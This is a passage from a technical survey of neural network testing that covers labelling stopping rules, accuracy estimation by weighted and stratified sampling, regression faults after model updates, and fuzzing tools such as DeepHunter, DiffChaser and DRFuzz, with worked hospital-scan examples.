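| The same, with five labels of patience | 27.6% | 85.4% | 17,659 |
| 50 correct predictions in a row | 32.9% | 90.1% | 18,272 |
| 100 correct predictions in a row | 56.1% | 98.8% | 18,015 |
| Upper confidence limit of the error rate below 5% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 17,647 |
| Under 5% errors among all labels so far (never happened) | 100% | 100% | 13,920 |

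AdaStop's default rule ranked fifth out of six on the measure that AdaStop is meant to maximise. Stopping after 50 correct predictions in a row ranked first. Waiting for 100 in a row took about 2,300 more labels and found about 100 more errors, a rate of 4.4%, so stopping at 50 was close to the break-even point. Widening AdaStop's window from 20 labels to 100 worked about as well, with a net value of roughly 18,250 dollars.

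A fixed budget of half the pool also beat the default. Shen and colleagues report that AdaStop reached 90% of that budget's net value, which puts the fixed budget's net value at about 18,400 dollars. But a tester couldn't have known beforehand that half was a good choice, and half would probably be too much for a more accurate network.

A run of 50 labels without an error isn't always long enough to justify stopping. If the break-even error rate is 5%, then at twice that rate 50 labels contain no error only 0.5% of the time, so such a run is good evidence that the true rate is lower. If an error is worth 100 labels, the break-even rate is 1%, and at twice that rate 50 labels contain no error 36% of the time. The required run should grow roughly in proportion to $v/c$, the number of labels an error is worth, which suggests about 250 labels in the second case.

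The formula also gives every misprediction the same value, however many similar ones the tester has already found. A team looking for distinct faults would have to replace $p$ with the chance of finding a new fault, which is harder to estimate. AdaStop assumes that labels arrive one at a time, but a hospital would probably send scans to its radiologists in batches.

### Why the errors found don't give the accuracy

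In the CIFAR-10 run, the network mispredicted 40% of the labelled images but 12% of the pool, so estimating its accuracy from the labelled images would give 60% instead of 88%. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that this distortion is stronger for overconfident networks. Scoring each network on its own most uncertain inputs could therefore also rank the networks incorrectly.

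No formula can correct the bias in a sample taken only from the top of a ranking. The 7,652 images that AdaStop left unlabelled had no chance of being selected, so the labels contain no direct information about them.

The tester can fill this gap with a small random sample from the rest of the pool. Suppose the tester labels 200 of the 7,652 remaining images and finds seven mispredictions. That is 3.5%, which suggests that the ranking has left about 268 errors among the remaining images. Adding the 945 known errors gives 1,213, an error rate of 12.1% for the pool. The standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is about one percentage point.

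### Sampling with unequal chances

A tester can also build the correction into the selection by giving every input a known chance of being drawn. Suppose a pool has ten scans, two with uncertain predictions and eight with confident ones. The network is wrong about one uncertain scan and one confident scan, so the true error rate is 20%. The tester draws one scan at a time and returns it to the pool before the next draw. Each uncertain scan has a 30% chance of being drawn each time, and each confident scan has a 5% chance.

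A draw then hits an error 35% of the time, which overestimates the error rate. To correct for this, the tester counts each error as 1 divided by the product of the pool size and that scan's chance of being drawn. The uncertain error counts as 1/(10 × 0.30), or one third, and the confident error as 1/(10 × 0.05), or 2. Correct predictions count as zero. The average result of a draw is then 0.30 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20, the true error rate.

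For $n$ draws from a pool of $N$ inputs, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $z_i$ is 1 for a misprediction and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance of drawing that input. This is the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which *DeepSample* uses in the simplest of its new techniques. There the chances are in proportion to a score such as surprise adequacy or one minus the top probability.

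The weighted estimate is right on average whatever the score, but it needs fewer labels than random sampling only if the score predicts errors well. In the ten-scan example, a single weighted draw has a variance of 0.19, compared with 0.16 for random sampling, because the confident error is unlikely to be drawn and has a large weight when it is. If both errors were among the uncertain scans, the variance would be 0.03, and the tester would need about a sixth as many labels as with random sampling for the same precision.

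### Finding errors and estimating accuracy together

Other techniques in *DeepSample* divide the pool into groups with similar scores and sample from each group. The hospital in the previous section has 2,000 uncertain scans that contain 900 errors and 8,000 confident scans that contain 296. The table shows the expected results of dividing 500 labels between these two groups in different ways. The last column is the standard error of the accuracy estimate after weighting each group by its size.

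| Labels from the uncertain and confident groups | Errors found on average | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, without groups | 60 | 1.5 |
| 100 and 400 | 60 | 1.2 |
| 200 and 300 | 101 | 1.1 |
| 400 and 100 | 184 | 1.6 |

Labelling more scans from the uncertain group serves both aims up to a point. Taking 200 scans from that group finds more errors than plain random sampling and gives the most precise estimate of the four. Taking 400 finds far more errors but leaves only 100 labels for the group that holds four fifths of the scans, so the estimate becomes less precise than with plain random sampling.

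These figures depend on the confidence scores. Suppose the hospital's new scanner makes the scores useless, so that both groups have an error rate of 12%. The split of 400 and 100 then has a standard error of 2.6 points and finds no more errors than random sampling. The split of 100 and 400, which matches the groups' sizes, is still no worse than random sampling.

DeepEST, the adaptive sampling method from *Operation is the hardest teacher*, draws its first input at random. Each later draw is either random or favours inputs linked by high scores to those already in the sample, and the method corrects for the changing selection probabilities at every step. According to *DeepSample*, DeepEST exposes more failures than an older method, cross entropy-based sampling (CES), but CES gives estimates with less variance.

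*DeepSample* compared five new techniques with DeepEST, CES and simple random sampling on nine classifiers and two networks that predict a number, each with five budgets. The new techniques did better in almost all cases. Their inventors ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Active testing

Kossen and colleagues choose each input based on the labels collected so far. Ideally, the chance of drawing an input would be proportional to the network's loss on it, which here is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. In the ten-scan example, each of the two errors would have a 50% chance of being drawn and would count as 1/(10 × 0.50), or 0.20, so a single label would give the exact error rate. But setting these chances requires already knowing which predictions are wrong.

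Active testing replaces the unknown loss with a guess from a second model, called a surrogate. To estimate accuracy, it draws each input in proportion to the surrogate's estimated probability that the network misclassifies it. The tester can retrain the surrogate after each new label.

Kossen and colleagues generally advise against using the network as its own surrogate, because the surrogate's predictions would then never differ from the network's. An input that the network gets confidently wrong would have a tiny chance of being selected and, if selected, an enormous weight. They suggest using a group of similar networks, or a different kind of model whose mistakes are less likely to coincide with the network's.

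Active testing never labels the same input twice, so it needs a different weight from the one above. The error estimate is the average of $w_m \ell_m$ over $M$ labels, where $\ell_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th input drawn and $w_m$ is its weight. The weight depends on $r_m$, which is that input's chance of being drawn divided by the chance it would have if all the inputs still unlabelled were equally likely:

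$$w_m = 1 - \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_m}\right)$$

If all the remaining inputs have an equal chance of being chosen, $r_m$ is 1 and so is every weight. For the first of 100 labels from a pool of 10,000, an input with ten times the equal chance has a weight of 0.11, and one with a tenth of it has a weight of 9.9.

These weights, known as LURE, keep the estimate unbiased however poor the surrogate is, as long as every input has some chance of selection. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that plain random sampling is also unbiased, so the extra work is worthwhile only if it reduces the variance. Kossen and colleagues report that active testing significantly reduced the number of labels needed in experiments that included Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100.

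### Samples that resemble the pool

Another approach is to pick a sample that resembles the whole pool and use its unweighted error rate as the estimate. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) introduced CES to do this. One of its examples is a hospital that adopts a network from a foreign provider and has to check it on its own patients. Confirming whether a scan shows a malignant tumour may require a biopsy, so the hospital needs to keep the number of labelled scans small.

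Their starting point is the law of total variance. If $H$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error, and $Z$ is something the tester can observe about every input, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[H] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}[H \mid Z]\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mathbb{E}[H \mid Z]\big]$$

The first term is the variation among inputs with the same $Z$, and the second is the variation between the averages for different values of $Z$. A sample that contains each value of $Z$ in the same proportion as the full set of inputs removes the second term. In the hospital example, $Z$ is the confidence group. The total variance is 0.105, of which 0.078 lies within the groups and 0.027 between them. Sampling 100 scans from one group and 400 from the other therefore takes about a quarter fewer labels than random sampling would need for the same precision.

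Li and colleagues tried grouping inputs by confidence, but found that this worked well only when the network suited the new data, and that performance dropped drastically when it didn't. This is a serious weakness, because the main reason to test a network on new data is that the network may not suit that data.

CES uses the outputs of the neurons in the last hidden layer as $Z$, because they should change less than the final prediction when the data drift. It divides each neuron's output range into equal sections, as k-multisection coverage does, and records how often the pool's inputs produce an output in each section. It starts with a few random inputs, then adds others that bring the sample's distribution closer to the pool's. It measures closeness by cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. Li and colleagues report that CES needed about half as many labels as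 random sampling for the same precision.

Practical accuracy estimation (PACE) also uses internal features. It clusters the pool with HDBSCAN, the algorithm used earlier to estimate faults, and takes inputs from each cluster in proportion to its size. *DeepSample* classes PACE as a heuristic that does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

### The choice of layer

CES and PACE both require the tester to choose a layer of the network. In the robustness study that tested DeepGini on planted errors, Hu and colleagues also tried CES and PACE with each of the last three hidden layers, using ten networks and 14 budgets from 50 to 180 labels. The table shows how often each method gave the most accurate estimate.

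| Layer used by CES and PACE | CES | PACE | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 49% | 3% | 49% |
| Second to last | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Third to last | 34% | 26% | 39% |

CES beat random choice when it used one layer, tied when it used another and lost when it used the third. PACE came first less often than random choice with each of the three layers. The best layer also varied between networks. For one MNIST network, PACE never came first with the last layer but came first at 93% of the budgets with the third-to-last layer. Without labels, a tester cannot know which layer to use.

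The tie is surprising because CES was designed for the last hidden layer. Counting first places does understate a method's advantage. If CES needed half as many labels as random sampling, its estimate would be closer to the true value in only about 61% of single trials, assuming that both methods' errors follow a bell curve. But Hu and colleagues averaged five runs wherever chance was involved, which should have made the better method win more often than that. Their results therefore cast doubt on the claim that CES halves the number of labels needed.

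For a hospital that needs one trustworthy accuracy figure, few methods are better than a random sample, or a sample drawn from confidence groups in proportion to their size. Neither requires choosing a layer or using a second model. The main drawback is the number of labels needed. For a network with an accuracy of 88%, 30 random labels give a standard error of about six percentage points, and 100 give about three.

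### Retraining on the labelled inputs

Teams that can retrain their network often add the labelled errors to the training data, but this works less reliably when the data have shifted. In the 2022 retraining study by Hu and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, random selection did better than the specialised methods once more than 70% of the candidates came from the shifted data.

A plausible reason is that a random sample already contains many unfamiliar inputs when they are common. If 80% of a hospital's unlabelled scans come from its new scanner, a random sample of 500 contains about 400 of them, and they are typical of what the network will see, whereas an uncertainty ranking would pick the strangest ones. If only 5% come from the new scanner, the random sample contains about 25, so a method that can detect the unfamiliar scans would help more.

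In their later robustness study, Hu and colleagues tested retraining on the pools with planted images. They split each pool in half, selected images from one half, retrained the network on these and the original training data, and measured the change in accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average change over ten networks, in percentage points. These averages are recalculated from the individual results because the published ones are all about 9% too small, apparently from dividing by 11 instead of ten.

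| Method | Original pool | With uncertain but correct images | With confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| DeepGini | 4.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Top probability | 4.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| ATS | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| PRIMA | 1.9 | −2.1 | 0.9 |
| TestRank | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the planted images, which are uncertain but correctly classified, make retraining ineffective, because more than half of the retrained networks lost accuracy. The way they measured accuracy may explain part of that loss. Half of the planted images were in the test half, where the original network classified all of them correctly by a tiny margin. Almost any retraining will cause the network to misclassify some of them. Retraining on randomly chosen images lowered accuracy by 1.1 points even though only about one in 11 of those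 images was planted, so the selected images can't be the whole cause.

In Hu and colleagues' study, the uncertainty scores gained more than twice as much as random choice on the original pools, but in Weiss and Tonella's replication no method beat random choice by more than 0.3 points on ordinary data. Weiss and Tonella's smaller figure deserves more weight because they trained 100 networks for each case study, while Hu and colleagues used one for each combination of dataset and design. The two teams also used different networks and training procedures, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters.

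Methods that are good at finding errors are not always good at choosing training data. On the original pools, PRIMA found about four times as many errors as random selection with the same labelling budget, yet retraining on the inputs it selected helped hardly more than retraining on random ones.

A team cannot measure the new network's accuracy on the labelled inputs it was trained on, so it has to hold some back, and these should be a random sample. With 300 held-out inputs and an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is almost two percentage points, about as large as many of the gains in the table. The team can detect smaller changes by running the old and new networks on the same 300 inputs, because only the inputs that exactly one network gets right affect the difference in accuracy.

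## What does a model update break, and which existing inputs show it?

Suppose the company that supplies the hospital's network releases an update. Doctors have learned where the prior version tends to fail, so they are most likely to miss errors on scans that it used to get right. These errors are regression faults. If $f_{\text{prior}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the two versions' predictions for an input $x$ with true label $y$, the input reveals a regression fault when

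$$f_{\text{prior}}(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f_{\text{new}}(x) \neq y$$

### Why accuracy hides regression faults

An update repairs an input if only the new version classifies it correctly, and breaks an input if only the prior version does. If it repairs $R$ of $N$ inputs and breaks $B$, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{R - B}{N}$$

The paper on DRFuzz, a regression fuzzing tool, describes an update that raised a network's accuracy from 87.67% to 87.88%. On 10,000 tests, that is a net gain of 21 correct predictions. The update may have repaired 21 inputs and broken none, or repaired 521 and broken 500. Based on the two accuracy figures alone, the number of broken inputs could be anywhere from zero to 1,212, the new version's total number of errors.

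A team with a labelled test set can run both versions of the model on it and count the regressions, but the scans in the hospital's archive have no labels.

### How many inputs do updates break?

Machine-learning researchers call regression faults negative flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured the negative flip rate, $B/N$, for many pairs of image classifiers. Two copies of the large network ResNet-152, which differed only in their random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate on ImageNet but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If flips in the two directions were equally common, replacing one copy with the other would break 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy.

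The table gives four of their other updates, all on ImageNet. The repaired column follows from the formula above.

| Update | Errors before | Errors after | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.39% | 6.44% |
| ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 9.28% | 4.89% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 11.41% | 4.03% |
| Same design, twice the training images | 28.58% | 23.65% | 8.91% | 3.98% |

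Even the update to DenseNet-161, which repaired almost three inputs for each one it broke, would introduce about 400 regression faults per 10,000 images. Regression faults also occur when both versions start from the same pretrained weights. The researchers trained a network twice this way on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and the second version broke 7.77% of the images.

These rates are still well below what they would be if the old and new networks made errors independently. With independent errors, the new ResNet-18 would break about 21% of the images (69.76% × 30.29%) instead of 6.44%. Networks trained on the same data misclassify many of the same images.

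Developers can train the new version to have fewer regression faults. Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the prior version's outputs, with extra weight on images that the prior version got right. In the update to ResNet-50, this cut the negative flip rate from 4.89% to 2.92%. The share of repaired images also fell, from 9.28% to 6.63%, so the new version was slightly less accurate than with ordinary training. A hospital whose doctors rely on the prior version might accept slightly lower accuracy to avoid new errors.

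*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) continues research on this problem. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to robustness, which an update can also weaken.

A change in the testing code can also look like a regression fault. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests whose results changed after the code that runs them was revised, even though the network's weights stayed the same. The hospital should therefore run both versions of the network with the same code for preparing scans and reading results, unless the update is meant to change that code.

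### Why tracing the changes doesn't help

After an update to ordinary software, testers analyse the source code to find which existing tests the edit could affect, as *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) explains. If a programmer changes how a hospital's billing program calculates discounts, testers don't need to rerun a test that never reaches the discount code, because its result can't change.

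Retraining a network usually changes almost all of its weights, and most of them affect the output for every input, so the same analysis would select the whole pool. But the predictions change on far fewer inputs. The two copies of ResNet-152 differed on only about a tenth of the images, even though their starting weights were unrelated. The tester can find those inputs by running both versions, but not from the size of the weight changes.

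### Disagreement as a signal

The table shows the possible cases when the prior version reads a handwritten digit as "4".

| Prior version | New version | True digit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Both are right |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | Both make the same error |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | The update broke this input |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | The update repaired this input |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | Both are wrong in different ways |

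Every regression fault is a disagreement between the versions, so a tester looking only for regression faults can ignore inputs on which the versions agree. Someone still has to label the disagreements, because the tester can't tell the last three rows apart without knowing the true digit.

Suppose the update in the DRFuzz example repaired 521 inputs and broke 500. The new version then makes 1,212 errors, 712 of them on inputs the prior version also got wrong. If the two versions gave different wrong answers on 200 of those 712, they disagree on 521 + 500 + 200 = 1,221 inputs, and 41% of these are regression faults. With 300 labels, a tester would find about 123 regression faults by picking at random from the disagreements, compared with about 15 by picking at random from the whole pool.

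Ranking inputs by the new version's uncertainty can select old errors as well as new ones. Only 500 of the new version's 1,212 errors (41%) are regression faults, so even a method that found errors perfectly would find regression faults only 41% of the time if it couldn't tell new errors from old ones. A real uncertainty score also selects many correct predictions, though it may favour new errors over old ones. Yan and colleagues found that negative flips in a pair of ResNet-18 networks had relatively high uncertainty, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate them from other images.

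The two signals should work better together. Suppose the prior version gave "4" a probability of 0.95, and the new version gives "9" 0.52 and "4" 0.44. This looks more like a regression than a case where the prior version gave the two digits similar probabilities and the new one is confident. A tester could label inputs like the one in the example earlier, although the prior version may have been wrong despite its confidence.

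Labelling disagreements also gives a precise estimate of the change in accuracy, because inputs on which the versions agree can't affect it. In the example, a random sample of 300 disagreements estimates the change with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 300 inputs drawn from the whole pool. The estimate doesn't measure the new version's overall accuracy, and comparing the versions' outputs can't identify the 512 inputs on which both give the same wrong answer.

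### RiskBlend's four signals

*RiskBlend* ranks inputs for regression testing by disagreement and other criteria. In its example, a hospital retrains a model that predicts which patients will return to intensive care. A physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to check each case, so labeling 300 cases would take 50 to 75 hours.

RiskBlend works with two-class classifiers of tabular data and calculates four scores for each input:

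- **Prediction shift** is the change in the probability of the positive class, $|P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{prior}}|$.
- **Boundary shift** combines that change with whether the predicted class changed and how close either probability is to 0.5.
- **History risk** is high when the input is close to a known regression fault in a labelled validation set.
- **Neighbourhood change** compares the input's 15 nearest training examples before and after the update, including their classes and distances.

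Boundary shift is the most important of these. It is the average of two terms. The first is the prediction shift $s$. The second is 1 if the predicted class changed, and otherwise $s$ multiplied by a closeness factor, which is 1 when either the old or new probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 when both are at 0 or 1. Suppose one patient's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.45 and another's from 0.95 to 0.60. The second probability moved further, but only the first crossed 0.5. Before rescaling, the first patient scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625. The second has a closeness factor of 0.8 and scores 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.315. The first patient should rank higher, because the second patient's predicted class didn't change and so can't reveal a regression fault.

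RiskBlend tests each signal alone on the validation set and weights it by the square of its APFD. A signal with an APFD of 0.9 gets 2.25 times the weight of one with 0.6. The final score is the weighted sum of the signals. The validation labels come from the data set aside during retraining, so a hospital that did the retraining itself already has them. A hospital that bought its network would have to collect them, and would also need both training sets to calculate neighbourhood change.

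### How much does RiskBlend add?

The experiments used four datasets, five types of classifier and four types of update, such as adding features or retraining with extra, slightly distorted data. Each of the 80 combinations ran 15 times. The table averages APFD over each dataset's 20 combinations, counting only regression faults.

| Dataset | DeepGini on the new version | RiskBlend |
|---|---|---|
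| Bank marketing | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Adult income | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Credit card default | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Random order scored about 0.5. DeepGini came very close to RiskBlend in some combinations. With one simple probabilistic classifier on the income data, DeepGini scored 0.996 and RiskBlend scored 0.999. With decision trees on the hospital and credit data, however, DeepGini did little better than random order, perhaps because a fully grown tree often gives one class a probability of 1, which leaves no uncertainty to rank inputs by.

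The comparison lacks an obvious baseline, which is to start by labeling, in random order, the inputs on which the two versions disagree. If these make up a share $D$ of the pool, the regression faults lie on average halfway through them, so the expected APFD is about $1 - D/2$. On average, the updates broke about 3.6% of inputs in the bank data and 14.0% in the credit data. If they repaired as many as they broke, the versions disagreed on 7.2% and 28%, and this baseline would score about 0.96 and 0.86, the same as RiskBlend.

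This calculation doesn't prove that the other signals are useless, because the real numbers of repaired inputs may differ. But the paper's own tests also suggest that they add little. Removing boundary shift lowered average APFD by 0.033 to 0.075, depending on the dataset, while removing history risk lowered it by 0.002 to 0.023. Removing either of the remaining two signals slightly improved the ranking. RiskBlend's lead over DeepGini probably comes mostly from running both versions, which a tester can do without RiskBlend.

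In one combination on the credit data, the random-order baseline averaged only 0.421 over 15 runs. An average that far below 0.5 would be extremely unlikely with as few as 60 regression faults in the test set. Either some test sets contained very few regression faults or something went wrong with the random orders.

None of the five classifiers was a neural network. The disagreement calculation should also apply to two-class networks, but a network with many classes can also change from one wrong answer to another, which makes disagreement a less precise signal.

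### Compressed networks

Compression is a common kind of update that doesn't involve new data. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 so that the network fits on a phone. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) observed in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models* that the original and compressed versions can give different predictions for the same input even when the compressed version's overall accuracy is high. To find such inputs, the fuzzing tool DiffChaser generates new ones, while PriCod ranks existing ones.

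*PriCod* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compares the output probabilities of the original and compressed networks in 17 ways, such as whether the predicted class changed and how far the probabilities moved in total. It also uses features from a ready-made image or text network. A ranking model then learns from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers tend to occur when the compressed network mispredicts.

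They first checked whether the size of the change alone is a useful guide to mispredictions. For each of 20 compressed networks, they ranked the tests by the total change in the network's probabilities and divided the ranking into ten equal groups. On average, the group with the largest changes contained 918 mispredictions and the group with the smallest contained 26.

Part of this pattern would appear even if compression affected every input equally. A two-class network calculates a raw score and converts it to a probability $p$. If compression shifts the score by a small amount $\delta$, the probability changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is half the Gini score multiplied by $\delta$. With a shift of 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025, while one of 0.99 changes by about 0.001. A large change in the probabilities is therefore partly a sign that the network was uncertain.

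The published counts for the ten groups imply an APFD of about 0.68. The table compares this estimate with the average APFDs of the full method and its baselines on ordinary test data. The last column gives the share of mispredictions found after labelling a tenth of the CIFAR-10 tests.

| Method | Average APFD | Found in the first 10% (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.501 | 10.5% |
| Total change in probabilities | about 0.68 | – |
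| DeepGini on the compressed network | 0.726 | 23.0% |
| Top probability on the compressed network | 0.727 | 23.0% |
| PriCod | 0.781 | 27.3% |

PriCod had the highest APFD on all 20 networks. But ranking inputs by the change in probabilities alone did worse than DeepGini, which doesn't need the original network. PriCod's lead must depend on how it combines the signals, and its ranking model also learns from 70% of each dataset, with labels that DeepGini doesn't use. Li and colleagues report that the comparisons between versions contribute to the result. PriCod is a reasonable choice for a team that compresses its own network, because the team will usually have the original and its labelled training data.

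Unlike RiskBlend, PriCod tries to find all of the new version's mispredictions. The original networks were 70.23% to 78.74% accurate and the compressed ones 70.03% to 77.43%, so the originals already made many errors. PriCod's APFD therefore doesn't show how early it finds the errors that compression introduced.

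## How does regression fuzzing create inputs that only the new version gets wrong?

*RiskBlend* and PriCod rank inputs that the tester already has. If the hospital's archive contains no underexposed scans, neither method can show that an update has made the network misclassify them. Regression fuzzing can reveal such errors because it makes new inputs by altering labelled ones. The altered copies keep the original's label, so one diagnosis can supply the right answer for hundreds of tests, as long as the alterations don't change the correct diagnosis.

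### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzers for ordinary software change an input file at random, run the program on it, and keep the file for further changes if it reaches code that no earlier file reached. Random changes to a picture's bytes mostly produce unrecognisable pictures, so *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) instead makes changes that should preserve the picture's meaning.

DeepHunter begins with a queue of images that the network classifies correctly and then repeats four steps:

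1. It picks a seed from the queue and makes altered copies of it.
2. It runs the network on the copies.
3. If the network's prediction for a copy differs from its prediction for the seed, DeepHunter saves the copy as an error.
4. If the prediction stays the same but the copy increases neuron coverage, the copy joins the queue as a new seed. DeepHunter discards the rest.

The last step lets alterations build up. A slightly blurred image of a 4 that the network still classifies correctly can return to the queue, and a later round may darken it too.

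Four of DeepHunter's eight alterations change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). DeepHunter moves an image's pixels at most once, because repeated moves are likely to make the image meaningless. For example, several small rotations could turn a 6 into a 9.

Changes to pixel values can accumulate within a limit. If only a small share $\alpha$ of the pixels has changed, those pixels can take any value. Otherwise, each change must be smaller than a share $\beta$ of the full range of 255. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.2$, up to 15 pixels could change freely. If more of them changed, each change would have to stay below 51. DeepHunter measures these changes from the image after any move, because shifting a digit by one pixel would otherwise look like a large change along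 the edge of every stroke.

Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, ran DeepHunter on an MNIST network for 2,000 rounds, starting from 500 images, which took about eight minutes. DeepHunter found 2,096 errors when it used basic neuron coverage to decide which mutated copies joined the queue, 1,124 with k-multisection coverage, and 390 with no coverage guidance. With three other coverage measures, it found between 1,124 and 2,096 errors.

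Coverage looks more useful here than in test selection, where it often did no better than random choice. But DeepHunter uses coverage to choose which altered images to alter again, so the gain may come from letting alterations build up rather than from what coverage measures. Returning the same number of altered images to the queue at random would show how much coverage itself contributes.

The choice of seed gave a similar result. DeepHunter found 2,096 errors when it favoured seeds it had used less often and 2,030 when it picked seeds at random. Favouring the newest seeds, as two older tools do, found only about 680.

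*DLFuzz* (2018) also tests a single network. It makes small changes to an image that raise neuron coverage and push the prediction away from the original prediction. It produced more adversarial inputs than DeepXplore, with smaller changes.

### Looking for disagreement

Fuzzing only the new version finds inputs it gets wrong, but the prior version may get them wrong too. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Tian and colleagues in which only 18 of 10,000 adversarial MNIST images revealed a difference between the compared networks.

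Xie and colleagues suggest a simple way to use DeepHunter for regression testing. The tester fuzzes the prior version, saves the altered images that this version classifies correctly, and runs them again after an update. Rerunning the saved images takes little compute. However, DeepHunter makes them without any information about the new version, so they reveal a regression fault only by chance.

*DiffChaser* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for inputs on which two versions disagree. It is designed for compressed networks, which usually behave almost exactly like the originals.

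Suppose a series of images changes gradually from a clear 4 at position 0 to a clear 9 at position 100. The original network switches from "4" to "9" at position 50, and the compressed network switches at 52, so they disagree only between those positions. Random alterations of a clear 4 will rarely land there. But near the switch, both networks give "4" and "9" similar probabilities, so a search can be guided by favoring alterations that bring those probabilities closer together.

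DiffChaser makes 1,000 noisy copies of an image and scores each by the gap between the network's two highest raw outputs, the numbers that it converts into probabilities. It then mixes pixels from the copies with smaller gaps, changes some pixels at random, and scores the results again. It repeats this until the versions disagree on a copy or time runs out.

In the main experiment, the researchers compressed three networks by storing some or all of their weights in 16 bits instead of 32. They gave each tool 100 images and two minutes per image. The table shows the share of images for which each tool found a disagreement. TensorFuzz is another coverage-guided fuzzer.

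| Network | Weights stored in 16 bits | DiffChaser | DeepXplore | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 1% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 100% | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1% | 95% | 6% | 0% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 100% | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |

DiffChaser also found disagreements between networks and copies that had been converted to another format without reducing their precision. It succeeded for 85% to 100% of the images with Apple's CoreML and for 4% to 18% with TensorFlow Lite. A thorough search can apparently find disagreements between almost any two versions, so finding some isn't evidence that an update is bad.

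DiffChaser starts with images that both versions classify correctly and looks for an altered copy on which exactly one version changes its answer. If that is the prior version, the copy doesn't reveal a regression fault. The researchers also acknowledge that their recommended setting finds disagreements quickly but with little variety.

Retraining can also move the switch much further than compression does. Suppose the new version switches at position 70. The two versions then disagree on every image from 50 to 70, and both may be confident about the image at 60. A search that rewards uncertainty will tend to stay near 50 or 70 and miss the confident disagreements in between.

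### One image in DRFuzz

*DRFuzz* (2023), a tool by Hanmo You and colleagues, searches specifically for regression faults. It starts with labelled images that the prior version classifies correctly. In each round, it picks a seed image, alters it with one of 16 mutation rules, checks that the result still looks natural, and compares the two versions' predictions on it.

The table follows a made-up example, a handwritten 4. Each number in brackets is the probability of the predicted class. The naturalness score comes from a separate network.

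| Image | Prior version | New version | Naturalness score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original | 4 (0.97) | 4 (0.90) | 0.70 | Starting seed |
| B, A rotated slightly | 4 (0.95) | 4 (0.62) | 0.71 | No fault yet |
| C, B with heavy noise | 4 (0.71) | 9 (0.80) | 0.35 | Rejected as unnatural |
| D, B darkened | 4 (0.93) | 9 (0.58) | 0.73 | New regression fault |
| E, B blurred | 4 (0.90) | 9 (0.66) | 0.72 | Same fault as D |
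| F, B with less contrast | 4 (0.88) | 7 (0.51) | 0.74 | New regression fault |

The rotation that produced image B makes the new version much less confident but hardly affects the prior one. B is therefore a promising seed, even though it doesn't reveal an error. Darkening B produces D, which the new version misclassifies as a 9.

DRFuzz counts each distinct pair of starting image and wrong class as one fault. D and E both come from A, and the new version classifies both as "9", so together they count as one fault. F adds another because the new version classifies it as "7". In a network with ten classes, a starting image can add at most nine faults. Counting this way keeps thousands of near-copies of D from inflating the total.

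### Rejecting unnatural images

DRFuzz gets the naturalness score for each altered image from the discriminator of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes artificial images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones.

The threshold for each copy is its seed's own score, so the comparison shows whether the alteration made the image look less natural. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would reject A and all of its copies in the table, even though A is a real image. The drawback of using the seed's score is that copies of a strange-looking seed only have to meet a low threshold.

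### Choosing a mutation rule

Some rules work better than others, and the best ones may depend on the update. For example, a network retrained on bright photographs may have become worse on dark ones. DRFuzz therefore gives each rule a reward based on how well it has produced varied regression faults, and ranks the 16 rules by reward.

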